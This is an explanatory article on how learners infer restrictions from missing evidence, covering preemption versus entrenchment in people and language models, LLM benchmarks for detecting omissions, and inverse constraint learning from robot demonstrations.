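*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that tested preemption and entrenchment separately in adults and children. Participants learned languages that combined invented verbs or nouns with small extra words called particles, and certain combinations never occurred in training. Some participants received only evidence from preemption, meaning that a form with the same meaning kept appearing in place of the missing combination. Others received only evidence from entrenchment, meaning that they met the verb or noun in uses with other meanings. Afterwards, everyone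 rated the missing combinations and combinations with new verbs or nouns, which they had no reason to think were restricted.

In all five studies, participants with evidence from preemption rated the missing combinations as less acceptable than the new ones. Those with evidence from entrenchment showed no such effect in any study. In three, the data favoured the absence of an effect, which is stronger than failing to find one. Zhao reanalysed these experiments. Samara and colleagues conclude that forms compete only if they have the same or similar meanings.

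Another experiment supports the same point without changing which forms occur together. In *Linguistic generalization on the basis of function*, Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught adults six invented verbs and two new word orders. One order described actions with a strong effect, such as a blow that sent an animal off the screen, and the other described actions with a weak one.

Some participants heard each verb in only one of the two orders. When they later described new scenes, they readily used a verb in the other order if it suited the scene better. Training had given them no reason not to, because a verb heard only in the "strong" order had only described strong effects.

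In a second experiment, each verb again occurred in only one order. But this time the speaker used one of the six verbs in the same order for both strong and weak effects, even though the other order would have suited half of those scenes better. Participants became much more cautious about using that verb in the other order, and about the other five verbs too. The verbs and word orders were paired exactly as they had been for the earlier group, so a learner who only counted forms would have behaved the same way in both experiments. The participants must have noticed that the speaker had passed up a chance to use the more suitable order.

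### Learning from how much other verbs vary

One restricted verb made Perek and Goldberg's participants cautious about the others, which suggests that people also learn how strict a language is in general. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, built a model that learns this. They compare verbs to bags of marbles and constructions to the marbles' colours. If every bag so far has contained marbles of a single colour, one black marble from a new bag suggests that the rest of that bag is black, but it would be weak evidence if the earlier bags had contained mixtures.

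The model is a hierarchical Bayesian learner, which means that it applies Bayes' rule at several levels at once. At the lowest level, it estimates how often each verb occurs in each construction. Above that, it estimates two numbers for the language as a whole. One, β, is the overall share of a construction. The other, α, describes how closely individual verbs follow that share, and is high if they are all alike and low if each has its own habits. If the model has heard a verb *n* times, *k* of them in a given construction, and we treat α and β as known, its estimate of that construction's share for the verb is:

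(*k* + αβ) ÷ (*n* + α)

Suppose 87.5% of a language's sentences use one construction, and the learner has heard a new verb once, in the other construction. If α is 100, the learner expects the verb to occur in the common construction about 87% of the time, from (0 + 87.5) ÷ 101. If α is 0.1, the same formula gives about 8%. The evidence about the new verb is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the learner has seen other verbs do.

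Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus taught adults one of two invented languages over five days. Each language had eight verbs and two constructions that meant the same thing. In the first language, every verb occurred in both constructions, with one construction seven times as common as the other. In the second, seven verbs occurred only in the common construction and one verb only in the rare one, so the overall proportions were the same. The participants then heard new verbs, each in only one construction. Those who had learned the first language used the new verbs in both constructions, while those who had learned the second mostly kept each verb to the construction they had heard it in.

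The model reproduced both results when Perfors and colleagues gave it the same sentences. For new verbs that appeared only in the rare construction of the first language, it predicted the common construction nearly 87.5% of the time, much as people did. A simpler version, which couldn't adjust its initial assumptions about how much verbs vary, predicted it only 60% of the time.

Perfors and colleagues then gave the model the verbs of giving and telling from recordings of adults talking to a boy called Adam. Without any corrections, it sorted them into those that occur in both constructions ("give") and those that occur in only one. Like a child, it was more likely to extend a rare verb such as "explain" to the wrong construction than a common one, and it made fewer errors as it received more of the recordings. It overgeneralised a verb that occurred only once in the full set less than a third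 as much as a verb that occurred only once in the first two fifths, because it had learned more from the other verbs in the full set.

This offers an answer to Baker's paradox, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the two theories, as Perfors and colleagues acknowledge. The model doesn't represent what constructions mean, so it can't distinguish a competing form from any other use. The data from Adam's family also included only two constructions, which mean nearly the same thing ("gave a pretzel to Dean" and "gave Dean a pretzel"), so nearly every use the model counted was also a possible competitor.

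### When the two theories come apart

The controlled experiments clearly favour preemption, but when older children and adults rated real verbs in 2015, their ratings followed overall frequency. One way to reconcile these findings is to consider what a listener would do without knowing what speakers wanted to say.

Suppose a child has heard "laugh" 1,000 times, including ten sentences like "Daddy made the baby laugh" (invented figures). If "laughed the baby" were allowed, speakers who wanted that meaning would choose it half the time. A child who tracks meanings counts ten opportunities, and the probability that speakers would pass over the form all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A child who ignores meanings has to guess how many of the 1,000 sentences were opportunities. If this child guesses one in a hundred, the form should occur in 0.5% of sentences, and the probability of never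 hearing it is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. Both children have good reason to reject "laughed the baby".

Suppose they have also heard "swim" 1,000 times, but nobody needed to say that someone carried others by swimming. The first child counts no opportunities and learns nothing about "swam his friends to the mainland". The second child makes the same guess as before, gets the same 1 in 150, and wrongly rules the sentence out. People accept sentences like this one, which suggests that they track meanings at least some of the time.

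By the same arithmetic, a short experiment might miss a real effect of entrenchment. After 50 sentences instead of 1,000, the second child's probability is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, which is hardly evidence. In a natural language, such weak evidence could build up over many years. Ambridge and colleagues found the effect of overall frequency in nine-year-olds and adults but not clearly in five-year-olds, which fits this explanation. But it would also fit slow learning by preemption, since older people have also heard more competing forms.

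Preemption may also work better for some listeners than for others, because it depends on expecting one form and hearing another. Goldberg cites findings that people tend to predict upcoming words less in a second language than native speakers do. She suggests that second-language learners therefore have fewer wrong predictions to learn from, which could be one reason they find such restrictions hard to learn.

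For natural languages, the main unknown is how often children hear a competing form when they would have expected the missing one. Researchers can't settle this by preventing a child from hearing a competing form, such as "made the baby laugh", for several years. Language models are easier to experiment on, and *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports causal evidence that preemption occurs in them.

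## Do language models learn from what their training text never says?

During its main stage of training, a language model gets hardly any direct negative evidence about grammar. It predicts the next word of a text, and the training program then adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. Models trained this way still give "she donated the library the books" a much lower probability than "she donated the books to the library". Researchers disagree about whether models learn to avoid the first sentence from training on sentences like the second.

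The training program tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each word is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so giving more to the words that do occur leaves less for the rest. Suppose a model assigns a share *q* of its probability to words that never follow a certain phrase. Moving that share to the words that do follow it could reduce the model's average loss there by −ln(1 − *q*). When *q* is 10%, the reduction is about 0.105 per word. When *q* is 0.1%, it is only 0.001, so the pressure against unseen words weakens as they become less probable. In effect, this kind of training assumes strong sampling, because any probability given to words that never occur raises the loss.

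The probability of "Tommy laughed me" depends on how likely "me" is after "Tommy laughed". Training lowers that probability whenever a text continues in some other way, as in "Tommy laughed at me" or "Tommy laughed loudly". This pressure doesn't show that a model treats one form as evidence against another. These sentences don't mean what "Tommy laughed me" is meant to say, so learning from them is closer to entrenchment than to preemption. "Tommy made me laugh" does have that meaning, but it doesn't contain "Tommy laughed", so it can count specifically against "Tommy laughed me" only if the model has somehow connected the two sentences.

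That connection could also have the opposite effect. All of a model's predictions depend on the same adjustable numbers, its parameters, so a change that makes one sentence more probable often does the same for similar sentences. Many English verbs allow both "she made the water boil" and "she boiled the water". A model that has learned this from other verbs might treat "Tommy made me laugh" as a sign that "Tommy laughed me" is also acceptable.

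### Evidence for preemption

Guo and colleagues looked for preemption in 14 models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested 120 verbs: 80 verbs of giving and telling, 20 that describe causing something, such as "laugh" and "break", and 20 like "pour" and "fill". For each verb they compared the form that people normally use with the alternative. They measured each form's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability, averaged over its words. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Each verb's score was the gap between the two forms:

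gap = surprisal of the unusual form − surprisal of the usual form

In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the gap was 3.12 bits per word for "donate" but only 0.21 for "give". Across the 80 verbs of giving and telling, the gaps correlated at 0.79 with people's choices between the same two forms. The correlation was higher for larger models, and in one family trained on the same text it rose steadily from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

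People find both forms of "cable" and "telegraph" about equally acceptable, but the model's gaps for these verbs were 1.82 and 1.74 bits. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the old-fashioned, formal texts in which the verbs mostly occur. If so, the model learned a habit of one style of writing as if it were a restriction on the verbs.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, they compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 that don't, matching the two groups for overall frequency. The average gap in LLaMA-2 7B was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second. The gap also correlated much more strongly with the competing form's share of a verb's uses (0.72, controlling for overall frequency) than with overall frequency (0.24, controlling for the competing form). The same was true of people's choices (0.58 and 0.12).

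Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, which means they trained the finished model a little further on chosen text. The extra text changed how often ten verbs of giving occurred in each form.

| Extra training text | Change in the gap, in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
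| Balanced text for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

They argue that if the model only tracked frequencies, tripling the usual form and tripling the unusual one should have had equal and opposite effects. Tripling the usual form had more than twice the effect, which they take as a sign that training on it suppresses the unusual form. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because the model's original training text already favoured the usual forms, so adding more of them might have changed the model more than adding a small amount of text with the unusual ones.

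### Taking the evidence away

Fine-tuning shows how a trained model responds to new sentences, but the model may have learned to avoid "Tommy laughed me" long before fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) instead used controlled rearing, which means training a model from scratch on a text after removing chosen kinds of sentence.

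Wang and colleagues trained models with 115 million parameters on about 26 million words of recorded conversations between children and caregivers. They studied six verbs that don't normally take an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". They first checked that a model trained on the full text had learned the restriction. It gave "Tommy made Mary laugh" a higher probability than "Tommy laughed Mary". The pattern reversed for verbs like "hit", so the model wasn't just favouring sentences with "made".

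They then made two versions of the training text for each verb. One removed every competing sentence, such as "Tom made me laugh". The other kept those sentences but removed an equal number of other uses of the verb, such as "he is laughing". The verb was equally common in both versions, so any difference in the results had to come from the kind of sentence removed. If preemption were at work, a model trained without the competing sentences should have found "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable, since the evidence against it was gone.

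The models mostly did the opposite. They generally gave the unwanted sentences lower probability when the competing ones were missing from the training text, so "Tom made me laugh" seems to have made "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable.

The text contained only 99 competing sentences for "laugh" and 15 for "smile", but even 15 would be plenty for an ideal learner. If speakers could say "smiled the baby" and would choose it half the time, the chance that they would avoid it all 15 times is 0.5¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. The models apparently didn't use the competing sentences as evidence against the form that speakers never chose.

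Wang and colleagues also tried removing the competing pattern for all verbs at once, 7,452 sentences, and compared this with removing the same number of other sentences at random. This time they found a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts. They suggest that a model cannot learn that the two patterns are related without any sentences like "she got the water to boil". That would explain why the competing sentences no longer made the unwanted form more likely, but not why they made it less likely.

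Another of their experiments fits better with the idea that negative evidence accumulates across verbs. They removed the competing pattern only for verbs that don't take an object and kept it for verbs like "boil", so a model could still learn the connection. For most of the six verbs, the effect was nearly as strong as before, though for "laugh" it reversed. The random comparison may also have contributed to the results, because it will have removed some ordinary sentences with objects. Those sentences are direct evidence for the pattern in "Tommy laughed Mary", and losing even a few might matter when the effect is weak.

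Wang and colleagues took models that were being trained on the full text and tested them just before and just after each batch that contained a competing sentence. If the preemption theory is right, such a batch should make "Tommy made Mary laugh" more probable and "Tommy laughed Mary" less probable. But the two probabilities tended to rise and fall together. This supports their account, though each batch held about 8,000 words, and the other words could have moved both probabilities in the same direction.

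### Two ways to keep score

Guo and colleagues scored the gap between two forms, while Wang and colleagues scored only the unwanted form. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the invented figures below, a model learns from one text without "made me laugh" and from another that includes it.

| Surprisal, in bits per word | Text without "made me laugh" | Text with it |
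|---|---|---|
| "Tommy made me laugh" | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| "Tommy laughed me" | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The gap grows from 2.0 to 2.8 bits, as it would under preemption, even though "Tommy laughed me" has become less surprising. A drop of 0.4 bits for each of its three words makes the sentence 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as probable. The gap widened only because the model's predictions improved even more for the sentence it was trained on.

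This happened with real models too. When Wang and colleagues applied the gap measure to their own results, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, although the unwanted sentences had become more probable. The same problem affects the fine-tuning experiment, because extra sentences like "she donated the books to the library" make that form more probable even if the probability of the competing form doesn't change. It may also affect the comparison between verbs with and without a competitor. Guo and colleagues chose the verbs with a competitor partly because one construction dominated each verb's uses, and models tend to predict a dominant construction easily.

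The gap is still a sensible measure of which form a speaker would choose. People judged the 80 verbs by choosing between two forms, so the correlation of 0.79 is good evidence that models share many human preferences. But it doesn't show whether the models learned from the competing forms to avoid the alternatives. The objection doesn't apply to the invented-language studies by Samara and colleagues, in which people rated each missing combination on its own.

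Some of the disagreement may have other causes. Meta's models are far larger than those of Wang and colleagues and learned from much more text, so they might have picked up a kind of preemption that the smaller ones missed. How a model divides up words also matters a little. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues reduced each word to its basic form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" counted as one verb. When they used ordinary text split into word fragments instead, most results stayed the same, but the single-verb effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction and agreed with preemption.

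Wang and colleagues also counted every competing sentence as a missed opportunity, which is too generous. If a joke makes John laugh, a speaker can simply say "John laughed". A fairer test would remove only the sentences where the speaker could just as well have used the missing form, but identifying them would require judgements about meaning that are hard to automate.

### Passives, datives and rare phrases

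Most other controlled-rearing studies examine how models come to accept a form they have never encountered, rather than how they come to reject one. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the unusual phrase "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural. Wang and colleagues report that models could learn about this construction without direct examples, from sentences such as "six months is all I need", which also treat several units of time as a single thing. Such sentences are indirect evidence for a form, and Wang and colleagues think their own models used "Tom made me laugh" in the same way.

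In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose between "gave the library the books" and "gave the books to the library". According to Guo and colleagues, this study showed that indirect patterns in the training text help shape a model's preference. It didn't test whether those patterns worked through competing forms or a verb's overall frequency.

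Leong and Linzen (2026) more directly address how a model learns that something is wrong. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, they looked for the signals that stop models from using certain verbs in the passive, such as "last" in "an hour was lasted by the film". However, they treated entrenchment as a whole and did not compare competing sentences with other uses of a verb, so their work can't settle the dispute either.

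One result suggests that preemption can depend on context. Misra and Kim (2026) exposed models to new verbs of giving in different sentences. Wang and colleagues report that the degree of preemption varied with the information structure of those sentences, roughly whether the gift or the recipient was already under discussion. A learner would need this sort of clue to recognise an opportunity, since speakers tend to choose between "gave the man a book" and "gave the book to a man" partly on that basis.

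### Finding a deleted line

Noticing that something is missing from a document it has just read is a different skill for a model from learning a restriction during training, because the model doesn't have to work out what should have been there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) makes the task easy by giving the model both a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The model must list the missing lines, which a simple computer program could find almost at once. The 4,302 documents are poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests, which are proposed changes to software.

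The score, called F1, combines two things. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists, and precision is the share of its listed lines that really are missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but very poor precision. The best model in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 across the three kinds of document, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Models were much better at detecting added text than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests.

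Their explanation is that a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for attention to pick out. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text when it predicts the next word. To test this explanation, they put a marker with the words "missing line" at each gap. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

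The markers give attention a target, but they also show exactly where each deletion is, so the model only has to look up the same place in the original. We would therefore expect better scores with markers even if attention handled gaps perfectly well.

The 2025 paper *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* suggests that attention can detect some absences. It reports internal features in a language model that are active only if a certain word has not appeared. One responds to an earlier word unless "twitter" is also present, because "twitter" draws attention away from that word and suppresses the feature. Such a feature can detect the absence of only one particular word, so it wouldn't help much in detecting that an arbitrary line of a poem is missing.

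The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what models can do. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, reran the benchmark with a later Claude model as part of a project on reproducing published results. They used one prompt from the original study and one that was more general.

| F1 score | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning (2025) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
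| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning (2025) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Later Claude model, original prompt (2026) | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 |
| Later Claude model, general prompt (2026) | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 |

Part of the improvement came from how the benchmark was run. On the first full run, the overall scores were only 71 and 59. They rose to 96 and 92 after Benjelloun and colleagues ran the benchmark in batches of 80 rows, checked that no rows were missing or out of order, and reran some batches. With these changes, poems and number sequences are essentially solved.

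The model scored low on pull requests because it listed too many lines, not because it overlooked the deletions. It found 99.9% of the missing lines with the original prompt and 92.6% with the general one. But it listed an average of 13 or 26 lines per document, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing, so most of the lines it listed were wrong. The leading models on AbsenceBench's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are all from 2025, so there is little evidence of how the newest models handle this part of the test.

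### When there is no original to compare

Deletions are harder to find when the model has to work out what should be there. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item or a missing one. It caught wrong items more often than it raised false alarms about correct lists. But it proposed the missing item no more often than it proposed the same addition to a list that was already complete. Smaller models suggested fewer additions, so more capable models added items more readily but were no better at finding what was missing.

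The same weakness matters in medicine, where AI systems draft notes from recordings of consultations and other models check the drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways to set up such a checker. They gave each checker the transcript of a consultation with one of two nearly identical notes, one of them flawed, and recorded how often it scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing one. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the notes.

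Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't help much. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts that the transcript established and then looked for each one in the note. This gave it specific things to expect, just as Holmes had to expect a bark before he could learn anything from its absence. The best version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. It was still unreliable when a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but mentioned in passing in another section.

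## Can a machine infer rules from the options that skilled people never take?

A model finds omissions in a document more reliably if it first lists what the document should contain. A learner that watches people do a task can sometimes calculate what to expect them to do, because it knows their goals and options. Suppose a commuter drives to work every day but never crosses the bridge, the quickest route. If the commuter otherwise chooses sensibly, something is probably keeping them off the bridge, such as a weight limit.

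Inverse constraint learning infers hidden rules from the rewarding options that demonstrators never take. The learner needs recordings of people doing the task, a numerical reward that expresses their goal, and a model of which actions are possible and where they lead. From these it infers a set of forbidden states, such as being on a bridge, or forbidden actions, such as turning left.

The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which explains people's behaviour by inferring the reward they are pursuing. It could explain the commuter's behaviour by giving the bridge a large negative reward. But Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a simple reward combined with strict rules often describes behaviour more briefly. For example, drivers want to arrive soon and must not hit pedestrians.

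### Choosing the likeliest rule

In 2018, Glen Chou and two co-authors proposed looking for paths that would have earned a higher reward than the ones people took. If people could have taken such a path and never did, it probably breaks a rule. Many possible rules usually fit this evidence, and their method had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry added a ranking based on probability.

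They assume that people usually choose good paths but not always the best one. The probability of a path is:

probability of a path = e^(β*R*) ÷ *Z*

Here *R* is the path's total reward, and β measures how reliably people choose the best path. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best path. *Z* is the sum of e^(β*R*) over all the allowed paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A forbidden path has probability zero.

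Suppose the commuter has four routes, and every extra five minutes makes a route a third as likely (invented figures).

| Route | Time | Share of trips if the bridge is allowed | Share if it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes | 60% | 0% |
| Ring road | 15 minutes | 20% | 50% |
| Town centre | 15 minutes | 20% | 50% |
| Coast road | 60 minutes | 0.001% | 0.003% |

If the bridge is allowed, the probability that the commuter never uses it in ten trips is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. If it is forbidden, the observed trips are about 9,500 times as probable. The commuter never took the coast road either, but forbidding it would make the ten trips only about 1.0001 times as probable, because the commuter would hardly ever have chosen it even if it were allowed.

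If a rule excludes a share *p* of the predicted trips, *n* trips that all obey it are 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ times as probable with the rule as without it. This is the earlier omission formula, with *p* in place of *t*. A child has to guess how often people would use a form if it were allowed, but this learner can calculate *p* from the goal and the map.

The best single rule is therefore the one that removes the most predicted behaviour without forbidding anything the demonstrators did. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm finds that rule, recalculates the predictions and looks for the next one. Choosing rules one at a time may miss the best combination, but the chosen rules always remove at least 63% as much predicted behaviour as the best set of the same size.

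The algorithm also needs a stopping condition. Without one, it would forbid everything that nobody had done, like a child who treats every unheard sentence as ungrammatical. Scobee and Sastry stop it when another rule would barely bring the predictions closer to the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version of the method with a penalty that grows with the number of forbidden states.

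### Good options and poor ones

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 100 simulated journeys across a grid of 81 squares, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It identified several hidden rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so its absence would be unsurprising even without a ban. As in statistical preemption, the absence of an option is informative when that option would have served the purpose and people chose something else.

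They also applied it to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned how people weigh distance from walks across the empty floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden. With those squares blocked, people had little reason to enter the rest, so the fact that they didn't added little evidence that the rest were forbidden too. The algorithm also wrongly marked three squares outside the obstacle. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but might also have inferred more false rules.

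The algorithm's output does not show why an option is missing. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. One particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared because its engine is too weak. The algorithm treats both limits the same way, as constraints.

Listing individual rules becomes impractical when a robot has many joints and can move continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from the same method but trained a neural network to predict whether an action is allowed. The network can do this for actions that are not on any list, but it still has to learn the limits from what demonstrators avoid.

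### The point of no return

Safe drivers avoid more than crashes. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall across the road, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 400 ÷ 8 = 50 metres

If the wall is 40 metres away, the lorry will hit it whatever the driver does. A competent driver never gets into that position, so it is missing from the demonstrations, just as crashes are.

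The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including failure itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that inverse constraint learning recovers this whole set and not just the failures. A driver who never crashes must also avoid every state that inevitably leads to a crash. The rules "never crash" and "never enter a state that makes a crash inevitable" therefore allow exactly the same driving, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which one the driver had in mind. The full proof assumes an ideal learner and demonstrators who visit every safe state at least occasionally.

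Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated robots that moved like cars around a round obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They trained a learner on about 200 demonstrations and compared its forbidden regions with the tubes they had calculated directly. The regions and tubes were similar. The forbidden region was larger for the less agile robot, and for the more agile one it nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers often mistook the learned region for the obstacle because they usually worked with agile systems.

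The rule a learner infers therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle or body. If a car can brake twice as hard as the lorry, it needs only 25 metres to stop from the same speed, so a learner that copied the lorry's rule would keep the car out of places where it is safe. Rules transfer better when they are learned from a vehicle that can stop or turn almost instantly, because they then forbid little more than the wall itself, and a planner can work out how far from the wall each vehicle must start braking.

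Qadri and colleagues propose learning from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. At 20 metres per second, the lorry's drivers avoid the last 50 metres before the wall and the car's drivers avoid only the last 25, so the lorry's brakes must be the reason its drivers avoid the stretch between 50 and 25 metres. Adding vehicles with still better brakes would further shrink the region that all the drivers avoid.

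The same dependence could help a machine learn about the demonstrator. If the wall's position is known, the learner can estimate the lorry's braking from the 50 metres that drivers avoid. If they avoided the last 70 metres instead, the extra 20 could reflect a one-second reaction time or a habit of leaving a safety margin. The learner would need other evidence to separate what drivers can't do from what they prefer not to do.

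### Learning without unsafe examples

Many versions of inverse constraint learning need examples of behaviour that might break the rules. In some, a robot gathers them by experimenting during training, which may cause accidents. Others use recordings of less careful operators. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate examples of forbidden behaviour by simulation instead.

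Their program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the actions at random and predicts the results. If a variation would bring more reward than the original, the program treats it as a violation. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward the robot could get afterwards, so a shortcut into a dead end doesn't count as an improvement.

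If the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, every better variation must break the rule at some point, because an optimal demonstrator would have used a better variation if it were allowed. Zhang and colleagues don't expect either condition to hold exactly. But when they checked the variations the program selected against the true rules in five simulated walking and running tasks, at least 92% contained a violation.

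The researchers compared the inferred forbidden region with the true one in four mazes. They scored the match as the area that both regions covered, divided by the area that either covered. The score averaged 0.707 for the new method, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods, which were also given data that might contain violations. In the walking and running tasks, robots trained with the new method broke the rules 34.6% to 96.8% less often than those trained with the main competing method.

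When Zhang and colleagues trained the program only on the better alternatives, which were presumed to be violations, it rejected every movement in the test data. It also needed the demonstrations to show which behaviour was permitted. When the researchers trained it only on the demonstrations and the assumption that these were optimal, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

Demonstrations are also more useful when they pass close to the limit. If the shortest path never comes near an obstacle, even a hundred perfect journeys won't show where the obstacle's edge is. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chose start and finish points so that the demonstrator's best path was likely to touch the part of the boundary the learner was least sure about. For a simulated drone, it classified 99.2% of test points correctly,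 compared with 94.2% when the start and finish points were random. A learner that only has old records can't choose these points, so it depends on the recorded paths happening to pass close to the limit.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

The calculation for the bridge assumes that the commuter cares only about time. If the bridge has a toll and the commuter is saving money, the ten trips look the same. The learner still calculates odds of 9,500 to 1 and wrongly concludes that the bridge is forbidden.

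Zhang and colleagues tested a learner that has only an approximate goal. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run forwards without moving certain joints too fast. With the true reward, it broke the rule on about 15 of every 1,000 steps. When they replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate, this rose to about 89. Training the network to match how small changes in movement affect the reward reduced it only to 67, though this correction worked much better in some other tasks. The method relies on small changes that would improve the reward, and an estimate can be wrong about which changes those are even when it predicts total rewards well.

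An inaccurate model of what is possible causes other errors. If the learner's map doesn't show the bridge, the learner can't notice that the commuter never uses it. If the map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, the learner may infer a rule against crossing it.

Demonstrators can also be less skilled than the learner assumes. A commuter who hardly cared about time might choose the bridge, the ring road and the town centre equally often. The probability of ten trips without the bridge would then be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58 rather than 1 in 9,500, so those trips would be much weaker evidence of a rule. A newcomer who had never heard of the bridge would also never take it, and their record would be no evidence of a rule.

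Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of this in another experiment, where the program knew the form of the rule and had to estimate one number from a single demonstration. The true limit on how far back a robot could go was −3.0 in two of the tasks. The program estimated it as −2.98 in one and −2.05 in the other. The researchers link the larger error to a demonstration that fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

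Scobee and Sastry's method also assumes that no demonstrator breaks the rule. It assigns forbidden paths zero probability, so a single illegal crossing in a thousand trips would make the learner reject a ban on the bridge. The learner could avoid this by allowing for occasional mistakes, as in the earlier calculation about speakers who sometimes use a forbidden form by accident.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested several methods on demonstrations from people who steered simulated robots with a keyboard. The people produced 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, all without a violation. In one navigation task, two established methods of constraint inference had safety costs of about 63 (lower is better). The learning algorithm that both methods build on had scored between 57 and 61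 with no rules. With different settings, one of the methods reduced the cost to about 43, but it no longer earned any reward. In another task, where the robot only had to stay within a boundary, the other method cut the cost by 98% compared with a learner that ignored safety.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method estimates how closely a situation resembles the demonstrations and lowers the expected value of unfamiliar ones, without producing an explicit set of rules. This reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with a learner that ignored safety. In the navigation task, however, the cost was still 34 and the reward about 5, while the people had earned about 11 with no violations. Evidently, none of these methods learned from forty safe demonstrations what the people knew to avoid.

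### Rules and dislikes

Even a learner with an accurate map and skilled demonstrators may confuse what people must not do with what they would rather not do. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by comparing people with different tastes. If one walker avoids rocks, the rocks might be forbidden, but if another crosses them, the first probably just dislikes them.

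In one simulation, walkers crossed a grid with grass, rocks and water. One type of walker preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter the water. The learner received ten paths from each type, mixed together and without labels. It repeatedly estimated which type had produced each path, updated its estimate of each type's preferences, and looked for tiles to forbid to both types. It recovered both sets of preferences fairly well and identified the water as forbidden.

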